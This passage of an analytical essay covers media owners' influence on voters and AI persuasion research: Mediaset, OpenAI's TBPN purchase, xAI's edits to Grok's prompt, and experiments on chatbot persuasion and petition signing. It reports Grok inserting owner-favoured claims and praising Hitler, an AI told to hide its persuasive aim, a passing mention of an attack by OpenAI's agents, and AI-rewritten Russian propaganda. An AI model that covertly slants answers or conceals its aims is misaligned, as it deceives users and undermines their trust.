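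Even the highest of these estimates falls far short of epistemic capture. Fox was the most popular cable news channel in 2008, and Barack Obama still won the presidency. But a six-point effect would have changed the winner of most recent American presidential elections.

### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

A media owner may be able to win votes without broadcasting news. Silvio Berlusconi built up his television company, now called Mediaset, in the early 1980s, when Italian private channels showed films, soap operas, quizzes and cartoons but no national news. He entered politics only in 1994, when he founded a party, Forza Italia, and became prime minister within months.

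Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019). The channels reached some places years before others, and hills blocked the signal to some towns while their neighbours received it clearly. They compared towns with good and bad reception before 1985, adjusting for how strong the signal would have been on flat ground. Most of the remaining difference in reception came from the terrain, which is unlikely to have had its own effect on later votes for a party that hadn't been founded by 1985.

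In 1994, Forza Italia's vote share was about one percentage point higher where early reception of Mediaset's channels was one standard deviation better. The advantage lasted for five elections, long after the whole country could watch the same channels. It came mainly from people who had been under 10 or over 55 when Mediaset arrived, the age groups that watched the most television. In those groups, people with early access were almost 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the party.

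The older viewers got used to Mediaset's channels through entertainment and kept watching after it added news programmes in the early 1990s. Those programmes favoured Berlusconi and may have persuaded them to vote for him. The Omegas also start with entertainment, in the form of animated series, and add news channels later. More surprisingly, people who had early access as children did worse as adults on reading and arithmetic tests than people from places without it, and they took less part in civic life. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple, populist language.

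A persuasion rate would make little sense here, because there was no political message for the first decade. In 2013, the places with early access gave more votes to Berlusconi's opponent, the Five Star Movement, which was also populist. So entertainment can change how people vote years later, but this is poor evidence that an owner can plan the result.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a live technology and business talk show that two former start-up founders, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, host for three hours every weekday. It had begun as a weekly podcast in October 2024 and had eleven staff. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN*, about 70,000 people watched each show, fewer than watch the evening bulletin on many local stations.

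OpenAI bought a show meant for a small audience. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Bought a Livestream No One Watches*, Coogan had written that TBPN was for about 200,000 "founders, executives, and position players in tech and finance". Its guests had included Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Sam Altman. Pixel Envy's author doubts that many executives have time for a three-hour daily livestream, though they might watch clips.

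Neither side disclosed the price, but the Financial Times put it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If the price was $200 million, OpenAI paid $1,000 for each person in Coogan's core audience. The show couldn't earn that back soon. It had about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 ranged from $15 million, in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, to $30 million, in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*. OpenAI then decided to wind down the advertising business. The hosts no longer have to please sponsors, but they now depend on OpenAI for their income.

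In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. It called this independence "foundational to their credibility" and said the agreement protected it. But the show now reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and OpenAI also said it would use the team's marketing and communications skills outside the show. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no chief communications officer at the time and may have bought TBPN partly for its staff.

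The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argues that these promises contradict each other. OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff at any time, so the hosts are independent only as long as the company wants them to be. Axios wondered whether executives from competing companies would still agree to appear.

Lehane replied that OpenAI had an interest in leaving the show alone. The more people saw it as independent, "the more effective it's going to be", he told Semafor (*OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem*, 2026). Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, and Coogan said they don't have to clear anything with anyone because the show is live. OpenAI noted in its newsletter that large companies have long owned news organisations, citing ABC, MSNBC and Bloomberg News.

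Lehane's argument for the hosts' independence is reasonable, but it holds only while OpenAI values their credibility more than it dislikes a particular story. Bloomberg is also an awkward example. When Michael Bloomberg ran for president in 2019, his news service told its staff not to investigate him and, in the interest of fairness, extended the ban to his Democratic rivals.

OpenAI still owned TBPN in November 2026, and the show still reported to Lehane, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a comparison of its coverage before and after the sale. The method used to study Sinclair would work well here, with similar technology shows as the control group. Good measures would include how the show covered the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and how many guests it had from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Even so, a comparison might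 find little change, because the show was already favourable to the industry when OpenAI bought it. Michigan Public (2026) described it as a mix of friendly interviews, industry gossip and celebrations of funding rounds, and Altman had known Coogan for more than a decade after investing in his first company.

CBS News provides more direct evidence of interference, though only from a single report. After David Ellison's company took control of CBS, he made the opinion journalist Bari Weiss its editor-in-chief. In December 2025 she pulled a *60 Minutes* report hours before it was due to air. The report was about Venezuelans whom the Trump administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues that the network's lawyers had cleared it and that the decision was political. Weiss said it needed more reporting and more effort to get the administration's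 side. A Canadian broadcaster had already put the original online by mistake, so viewers could compare it with the version CBS aired in January, which was largely the same with added statements from the government. The story was delayed and somewhat softened, but this one case doesn't show whether CBS's coverage changed overall.

### When the owner changes a chatbot's answers

A chatbot's owner can change what it tells people about politics without persuading a newsroom. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation and users don't normally see. The owner can also retrain the model or change which sources it looks up. Most of the documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X, so thousands of people can notice when something goes wrong.

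In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company had removed it.

Three months later, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims. xAI admitted that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its rules but didn't name the person responsible. It promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's prompts.

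Musk has also publicly promised to change Grok's answers. In July 2025, Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, a frequent concern of Musk's. The New York Times, which reported the exchange that September, also put 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of its prompt. By July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So Musk's company could shift Grok's politics with a few sentences in the prompt, but not precisely.

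It could also lose control. In the same week, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one that encouraged Grok to offend politically correct people. Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects like the war in Gaza. xAI said that nobody had told it to do this. When asked for its opinion, Grok looked for what the company or Musk had said, and xAI changed the prompt to stop this.

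Other restrictions are easier to see. Google announced before the 2024 elections that its chatbot would decline many questions about them. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and Chinese rules require AI services to follow the government's positions. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that information is missing and can look elsewhere.

No study has measured whether any of these changes altered what Grok's users believe. But the changes are stronger evidence of an owner's control over content than anything from television. Sinclair had to put new managers in its stations, and some experienced presenters resigned over the partisan material. At xAI, one employee could apparently change the answers for every user without anyone's approval. The public noticed the crudest changes within days because they were so strange. The Times found the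 broader shift only by asking the same questions repeatedly. It could compare versions because xAI had published the prompts, a record that a company wouldn't leave if it made the same change through training.

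## How much does conversation with AI change minds and behaviour?

Nobody has measured how Grok's altered answers affected its users' opinions, but researchers have run many experiments on chatbots told to change people's minds. A conversation of about ten minutes typically moves people's opinion on a policy by 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots now do this better than people skilled at persuasion who have to type. Most of the change disappears within months, though, and getting people to act is a different task from changing their opinions.

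This lead over humans is fairly new. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and humans had about the same influence on attitudes and behaviour. The meta-analysis came out in 2023, so it mostly covers systems older than ChatGPT.

### How the experiments work

In most of the experiments, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanges typed messages with a chatbot for several minutes, and then rates the statement again. The control group either has no conversation or talks to a chatbot about something neutral.

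The participants are paid volunteers, often recruited through the survey site Prolific for about £12 an hour. They have agreed to read, so people who would never sign up for a political conversation may respond differently.

Text-only conversation also suits AI, which can write several hundred words in a second. A human in the same room could talk faster than they could type, and could use tone and facial expression. The restriction to text may not matter much, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

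The human persuaders in these experiments are strangers to the people they talk to, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better. But the chatbot is also new to the participants, and none of the experiments tests what Barnes worried about, an assistant that somebody has relied on for years.

The main studies come from overlapping teams. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, led three of them. David Rand worked on the two papers, in Science and Nature, that brought the subject wide attention in December 2025. The teams registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results but does not replace replication by other groups.

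### Facts work better than personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest of these studies. It covered 19 language models, 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average.

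Talking with GPT-4.5 moved participants' opinions by 3.6 points more than reading a 200-word argument it had written, or about 50 percent more. Earlier the same year, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The later study had nearly 77,000 participants, so it could detect a difference that smaller studies miss.

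Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others using nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Across all the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This counts against Kastner's reply to his critics, which relied on personalised nudging. It also counts somewhat against Tegmark's persuasion sequences, though an assistant with years of stored conversations would have far more information about its user than these models had.

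Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, when developers later shape how a model responds, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The experiment can't show what OpenAI changed, or whether it meant to make the model more persuasive.

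Hackenburg's team also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose:

1. They trained a second AI on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind.
2. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies.
3. The second AI scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, can run on a laptop. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to the leading companies' models, perhaps because their draft replies were so similar that choosing between them made little difference.

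So a company with the biggest model can't count on being the only effective persuader. Critics with an open model would still need data on which conversations change people's minds, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more of it than those critics could.

The researchers also varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". Arguing from the listener's own moral values did worse than the basic instruction. So did "deep canvassing", which relies on asking open questions and listening without judgement.

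The researchers estimated that an AI combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information could move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. The estimates are for ordinary policy issues, on which many people have never heard a detailed argument.

### Voters in three countries

People know much more about presidential candidates than about most policies, so their preferences between candidates should be harder to change. In their Nature paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this during real campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 citizens rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that argued for one of them.

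The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. The site also reports that the effect for Harris was about four times that of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, people who already supported the chatbot's candidate changed only slightly.

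Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 people who hadn't planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot. One in 35 people who hadn't planned to vote for Trump said they would after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the proportion who switched was roughly one in ten.

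The chatbot figure of one in 21, or 4.8 percent, is close to the main estimates of how many viewers Fox News persuaded in 2000. But the Fox estimates use election results, while the chatbot figure is based on what people said a few minutes after the conversation. Some of them would presumably have changed their answer anyway.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might have made them more guarded or more willing to hear it out. A voter who asks an assistant about a candidate's tax plan doesn't expect persuasion, so the experiment doesn't show how much a hidden slant would influence that voter.

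### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four more experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 to test whether AI could persuade better than people who are good at it. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The first three covered ten British policy questions. The AI side used leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and told them to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

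The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could choose their issues, do research in advance, and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000. The debaters also practised on real participants for about an hour and a half beforehand.

AI moved opinions by 13.9 points in the first two experiments. It moved them 8.2 points more than laypeople did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The gap with the debaters is 6.0 points when the comparison includes only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment.

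In the second experiment, 43 debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. No individual debater or layperson did better than the AI's average.

The third experiment brought in 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers. They got the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more.

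In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI was 6 points ahead of them.

But the chat software slowed the humans down. It blocked pasting, to stop them copying answers from another AI, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign worker can send a prepared paragraph in seconds. Letting the humans do the same might have closed part of the gap between them and the AI, because the gap seems to come mainly from how much each side could write.

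### Taking away AI's speed

Elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test how much these differences mattered, the researchers held the AI to human limits in some of the second experiment's conversations.

Adding a delay of about 92 seconds was simple. Controlling length was harder, because some models kept writing more than the instructions allowed and others wrote less. The researchers therefore set a new target each day with this formula:

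ℓt = (E − pt × Mt) / (1 − pt)

- ℓt is the message length they asked for on day t.
- E is the debaters' average length, with a target value of 51 words.
- Mt is the model's average length up to that day.
- pt is the share of the planned conversations already completed.

If a model averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, the formula would give (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words for the rest. The throttled models ended up averaging 55 words.

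The throttled AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed AI. The coached debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive than the full-speed AI, so the throttled AI did about as well as they did. Matching coached champions is still impressive, but the test suggests that the full-speed AI's lead came from how much it wrote and how fast, rather than from arguments or psychological tricks that people couldn't find.

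### Counting the claims

Longer messages have room for more factual claims. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in one conversation. The throttled AI made about 12 claims per conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37, or about one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for claim density, the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI had to write less, its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by nearly 12 points, while its scores for being enjoyable and for being understanding fell by 6 or 7.

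This does not prove that the claims themselves cause the persuasion. The throttling test changed speed, length and the number of claims at the same time. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but nobody randomly varied the claims while holding everything else fixed.

Extra claims also seem to bring diminishing gains. In the Science paper, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. In the throttling test, 25 fewer claims reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim. If each tripling of claims adds about 4 points, as the increase from 12 to 37 did, another 4 points would take roughly 114 claims, which is more than most people would read in one sitting.

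It isn't clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong without weighing each item, in which case filler would persuade them about as well as researched claims.

### Whether the claims are true

False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" also had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

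Persuasive models tend to make more mistakes. In the Science paper, an AI fact-checker rated 81 percent of all claims accurate, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of human fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The setup estimated to be most persuasive would make about 22 claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them false.

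The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. An owner who wanted to steer opinion through a chatbot would therefore have little reason to make it lie, because a slanted selection of true facts should work about as well and would leave fact-checkers nothing to correct.

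Errors can also favour one side without anyone intending it. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary on the Nature paper, quoted by Nature Asia, warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are told to be truthful.

People become more suspicious when they can recognise that an AI is wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered 888 people money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

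People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9 percent of the time. The gap was larger when they argued for the wrong answer (45.7 percent for Claude against 35.4 for humans) than for the right one (88.6 against 85.1). People working alone got 70 percent of the questions right, compared with 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

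But Claude's lead shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. Most of the decline was on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Rejecting a human partner's false argument in the same way didn't change how often people followed that partner's advice.

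A follow-up tested another model, DeepSeek v3, which was not clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment. DeepSeek was better than them at arguing for wrong answers, and it too became less persuasive as the quiz went on.

These results fit Mercier's view that people keep track of who has misled them. They also support Barnes's warning that an assistant would gain trust by being right about things its user can check. A quiz taker may already know the answer, but few people know enough about liability law to catch a chatbot's error.

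Suspicion of a chatbot's motives may protect people as well. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found in an experiment that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Revealing a chatbot's instructions had a similar effect in the British disclosure experiment. In both cases, participants had to be told or suspect that the chatbot favoured one side.

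### What remains months later

Most of the effect wears off. In the *Science* paper, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

The longest follow-up comes from the study that compared AI with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in its first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, talking to an AI had moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately afterwards, and a 1.9-point difference from the control group remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

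The AI's remaining effect could be from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance. Still, it would be surprising for one chat of about 14 minutes to have any effect after most of a year. The result also makes it less likely that participants had just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Together, the studies suggest that the effect on opinions fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank by 60 percent every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. This comparison is rough, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different people and models.

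A news outlet or an assistant would talk to the same person repeatedly. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 13 points and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift just after a conversation would then level off at about 22 points (13 divided by 0.6). The true figure would be lower if people got tired of the arguments or caught the chatbot misleading them, and higher if repetition made opinions last longer. None of these studies measured repeated conversations over months, so the size of a lasting effect is a guess.

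### Getting people to act

An actor who took over the news would ultimately need votes, laws or appointments, so shifting people's opinions on a 100-point scale would not be enough. To measure action, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on causes including nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Their two experiments involved 14,779 British adults.

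Participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes. The AI had instructions to get them to sign but not to reveal this aim. The researchers counted only people who completed every step of signing, which meant opening a separate page, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to get emails from the campaign.

The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the campaign group an average of 8 pence more from their bonus. These acts took little effort or money, and the study doesn't show that AI could get people to do something more demanding.

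The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts tested whether AI or canvassers raised more money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts per donor, though slightly more people also donated.

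About four and a half months later, the participants got another £1 and the same choice. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave. A charity can keep the donations it has already received, so the fading matters less to it than to someone who wants lasting support. The sums were also tiny, whereas AppcoUK's real donors had given about £36.50 each of their own money over the seven years.

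In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a method changed support for a petition and how much it increased signing (0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction, and 0.18 across eight strategies). Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

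I wouldn't conclude from this that opinions and actions are unrelated. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate link, because a correlation has to be above about 0.51 to be statistically significant with 15 combinations, and above about 0.71 with eight strategies. All eight strategies also increased signing by fairly similar amounts, which left little variation to explain. And the correlations compare methods, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

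The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signatures mostly among those who already supported it. The signature result fits Hopkins and Ladd's finding that Fox News mostly strengthened existing loyalties.

Someone trying to block an AI liability law might therefore not need to change many minds. If 100,000 people who already disliked the law talked to a chatbot about it, a 13-point rise in the share who sign a petition would mean 13,000 more signatures against the law, though an opinion poll the next day might show no change.

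## Do these effects carry over to mass news audiences?

The hypothetical petition campaign began with 100,000 people who had already talked to a chatbot about the law. Researchers can pay people to have such conversations, but a company or a campaign has to attract them some other way. The effect on the whole public depends on how many people a message reaches, as in the persuasion formula, and on how much of the change lasts.

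### From one conversation to a population

Suppose 10 percent of a country's adults each have one conversation with a persuasive AI, and the rest have none. If the conversation moves people by 12.9 points, as it did in the study with the longest follow-up, the national average moves by 1.29 points (0.10 × 12.9). Months later, when 1.9 points of the effect remain, the shift in the national average has fallen to 0.19 points.

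This calculation assumes that ordinary people respond like paid volunteers, that nobody repeats the arguments to a friend, and that nobody hears the other side. Ten percent is also roughly the share of people who use a chatbot for news each week, and far fewer would discuss any particular law with one. If one in ten of those users did, the average would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points later.

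Repetition could make the effect much larger. In the earlier invented example, monthly conversations eventually kept people about 22 points from where they started. If a tenth of the population had those conversations, the average would stay about 2.2 points from its starting point for as long as the conversations continued. Opposing messages would reduce the effect. If a rival chatbot argued the other side equally well to a different 5 percent of adults, the initial 1.29-point shift would shrink to about 0.65.

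A small effect could decide a close election. One in 21 people who hadn't planned to vote for Kamala Harris said they would after talking to a chatbot that supported her. If half of all voters oppose a candidate, and a tenth of those have a similar conversation the day before the election, about 0.24 percent of all voters switch. That changes the margin by up to 0.48 points, because each switch can also take a vote from the opponent. Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 points in 2020. The effect wouldn't have to last beyond polling day, but it wouldn't be enough for a candidate five points behind to win.

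Ben Tappin, a co-author of several of the persuasion experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that messages vary far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. If he is right, a slightly slanted summary on a large search engine could change more minds than a highly persuasive chatbot with few users.

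### What it costs to start a conversation

Most persuasion experiments leave out the cost of getting people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to include it. In the first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, the chatbot did no better than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

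The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 people to type at least one message, or $3.68 per conversation including computing costs. Offering $1 to take part reduced the cost to $2.64. But of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, only 73, fewer than 1%, sent two or more messages. If 130 million Americans responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and 57,000 of them would change their minds.

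Chen and colleagues put the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for video ads, but their comparison strongly favors the chatbots. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain in real life, where people can look away. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The team used the lowest answer, 1 percent, for the ads and applied no reduction to the chatbots. With the median answer, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter (5 cents per viewing, divided by an effect of 0.7 percentage points), far less than any of the chatbot estimates. The study also counts people as "persuaded voters" if they changed their minds about a policy, which may not change their vote.

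Chatbots have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and found that they were more persuasive than campaign videos. Doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would halve the cost per persuaded person, but it wouldn't make more people accept the invitation to talk.

These costs mostly limit campaigns and other outsiders, since users come to a popular assistant on their own. But those users may rarely bring up the subject the assistant's owner cares about, and an assistant that kept raising AI liability in answers about tax forms would soon attract attention, as Grok did when it brought up South Africa in answers about baseball.

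### Articles written by AI

People mostly read or watch the news without responding. Persuasion seems to lose only part of its effect without a conversation, since GPT-4.5's written arguments moved opinions about two thirds as far as its conversations did.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-written articles with real propaganda. The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns originating in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles on the same topics. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

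Of the people who hadn't read an article on the topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's articles. Agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 52.7 percent when a fluent English speaker improved the model's instructions and the researchers counted only the most persuasive of three drafts. The researchers used the survey results to identify that draft, so a propagandist would have to run a similar test or guess.

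GPT-3's persuasion rate was therefore about 25 percent (19.1 divided by 75.6), several times the main estimates for Fox News in 2000. But few participants could have known much about Saudi promises or medical shortages in Syria, and they answered soon after reading. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a British policy supported it after talking to AI. That figure isn't a persuasion rate, because it includes people who would have changed their answer anyway, but it suggests that conversation with AI can persuade many people who have already taken a side.

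A Russian influence operation has since adopted AI. Its site DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from outlets such as the Gateway Pundit and RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Parts of the operators' instructions leaked into published articles. According to one leaked note, the article took a cynical tone about the US government and NATO. The AI also scored articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose what to publish.

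In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after the change. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busiest earlier period, and it covered a wider range of topics. The team also showed 880 Americans articles from both periods about the war in Ukraine. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and people found the site equally credible.

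The survey participants weren't DC Weekly's own readers, so the study can't show how many people the site persuaded. Its best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, while the many rewritten articles served mainly as a backdrop that made the site look real. The Wire by Acutus also had a backdrop, but no story that people wanted to spread.

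AI can also help a campaign repeat its message. Propagandists often post the same text from many accounts, which makes the campaign easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines what happens if AI rewords the message each time. A network of outlets with one hidden owner could likewise reword a single claim to make it look like several independent reports.

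### Slanted summaries and suggestions

People can see an AI summary at the top of a search page without asking for it and without a story going viral. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. The pages had no AI summary, one that stressed benefits, or one that stressed harms.

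Seeing a slanted summary moved people's attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation toward its slant, compared with people who saw no summary, so people who saw opposite slants ended up about half a standard deviation apart. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, each summary's effect would be 6 to 8 points, somewhat less than the effect of a ten-minute conversation.

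The summaries had less effect on support for policies. Those that stressed harms moved it by 0.23 standard deviations, but those that stressed benefits made no clear difference. Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic or had more trust in AI. Health topics aren't as partisan as presidential elections, and people in a study may pay more attention to a mock page than to their own search results.

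Tests of real summaries have found little sign of deliberate slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) evaluated 41,331 summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser made of articles from 15 American outlets across the political spectrum. The summaries were broadly accurate and had less political bias and negative emotion than the originals. This doesn't contradict the broadcasters' poor results, because condensing an open article is easier than finding and combining the news. An owner who slants a newspaper may lose some influence over readers who use such a browser, and the browser's maker may gain some.

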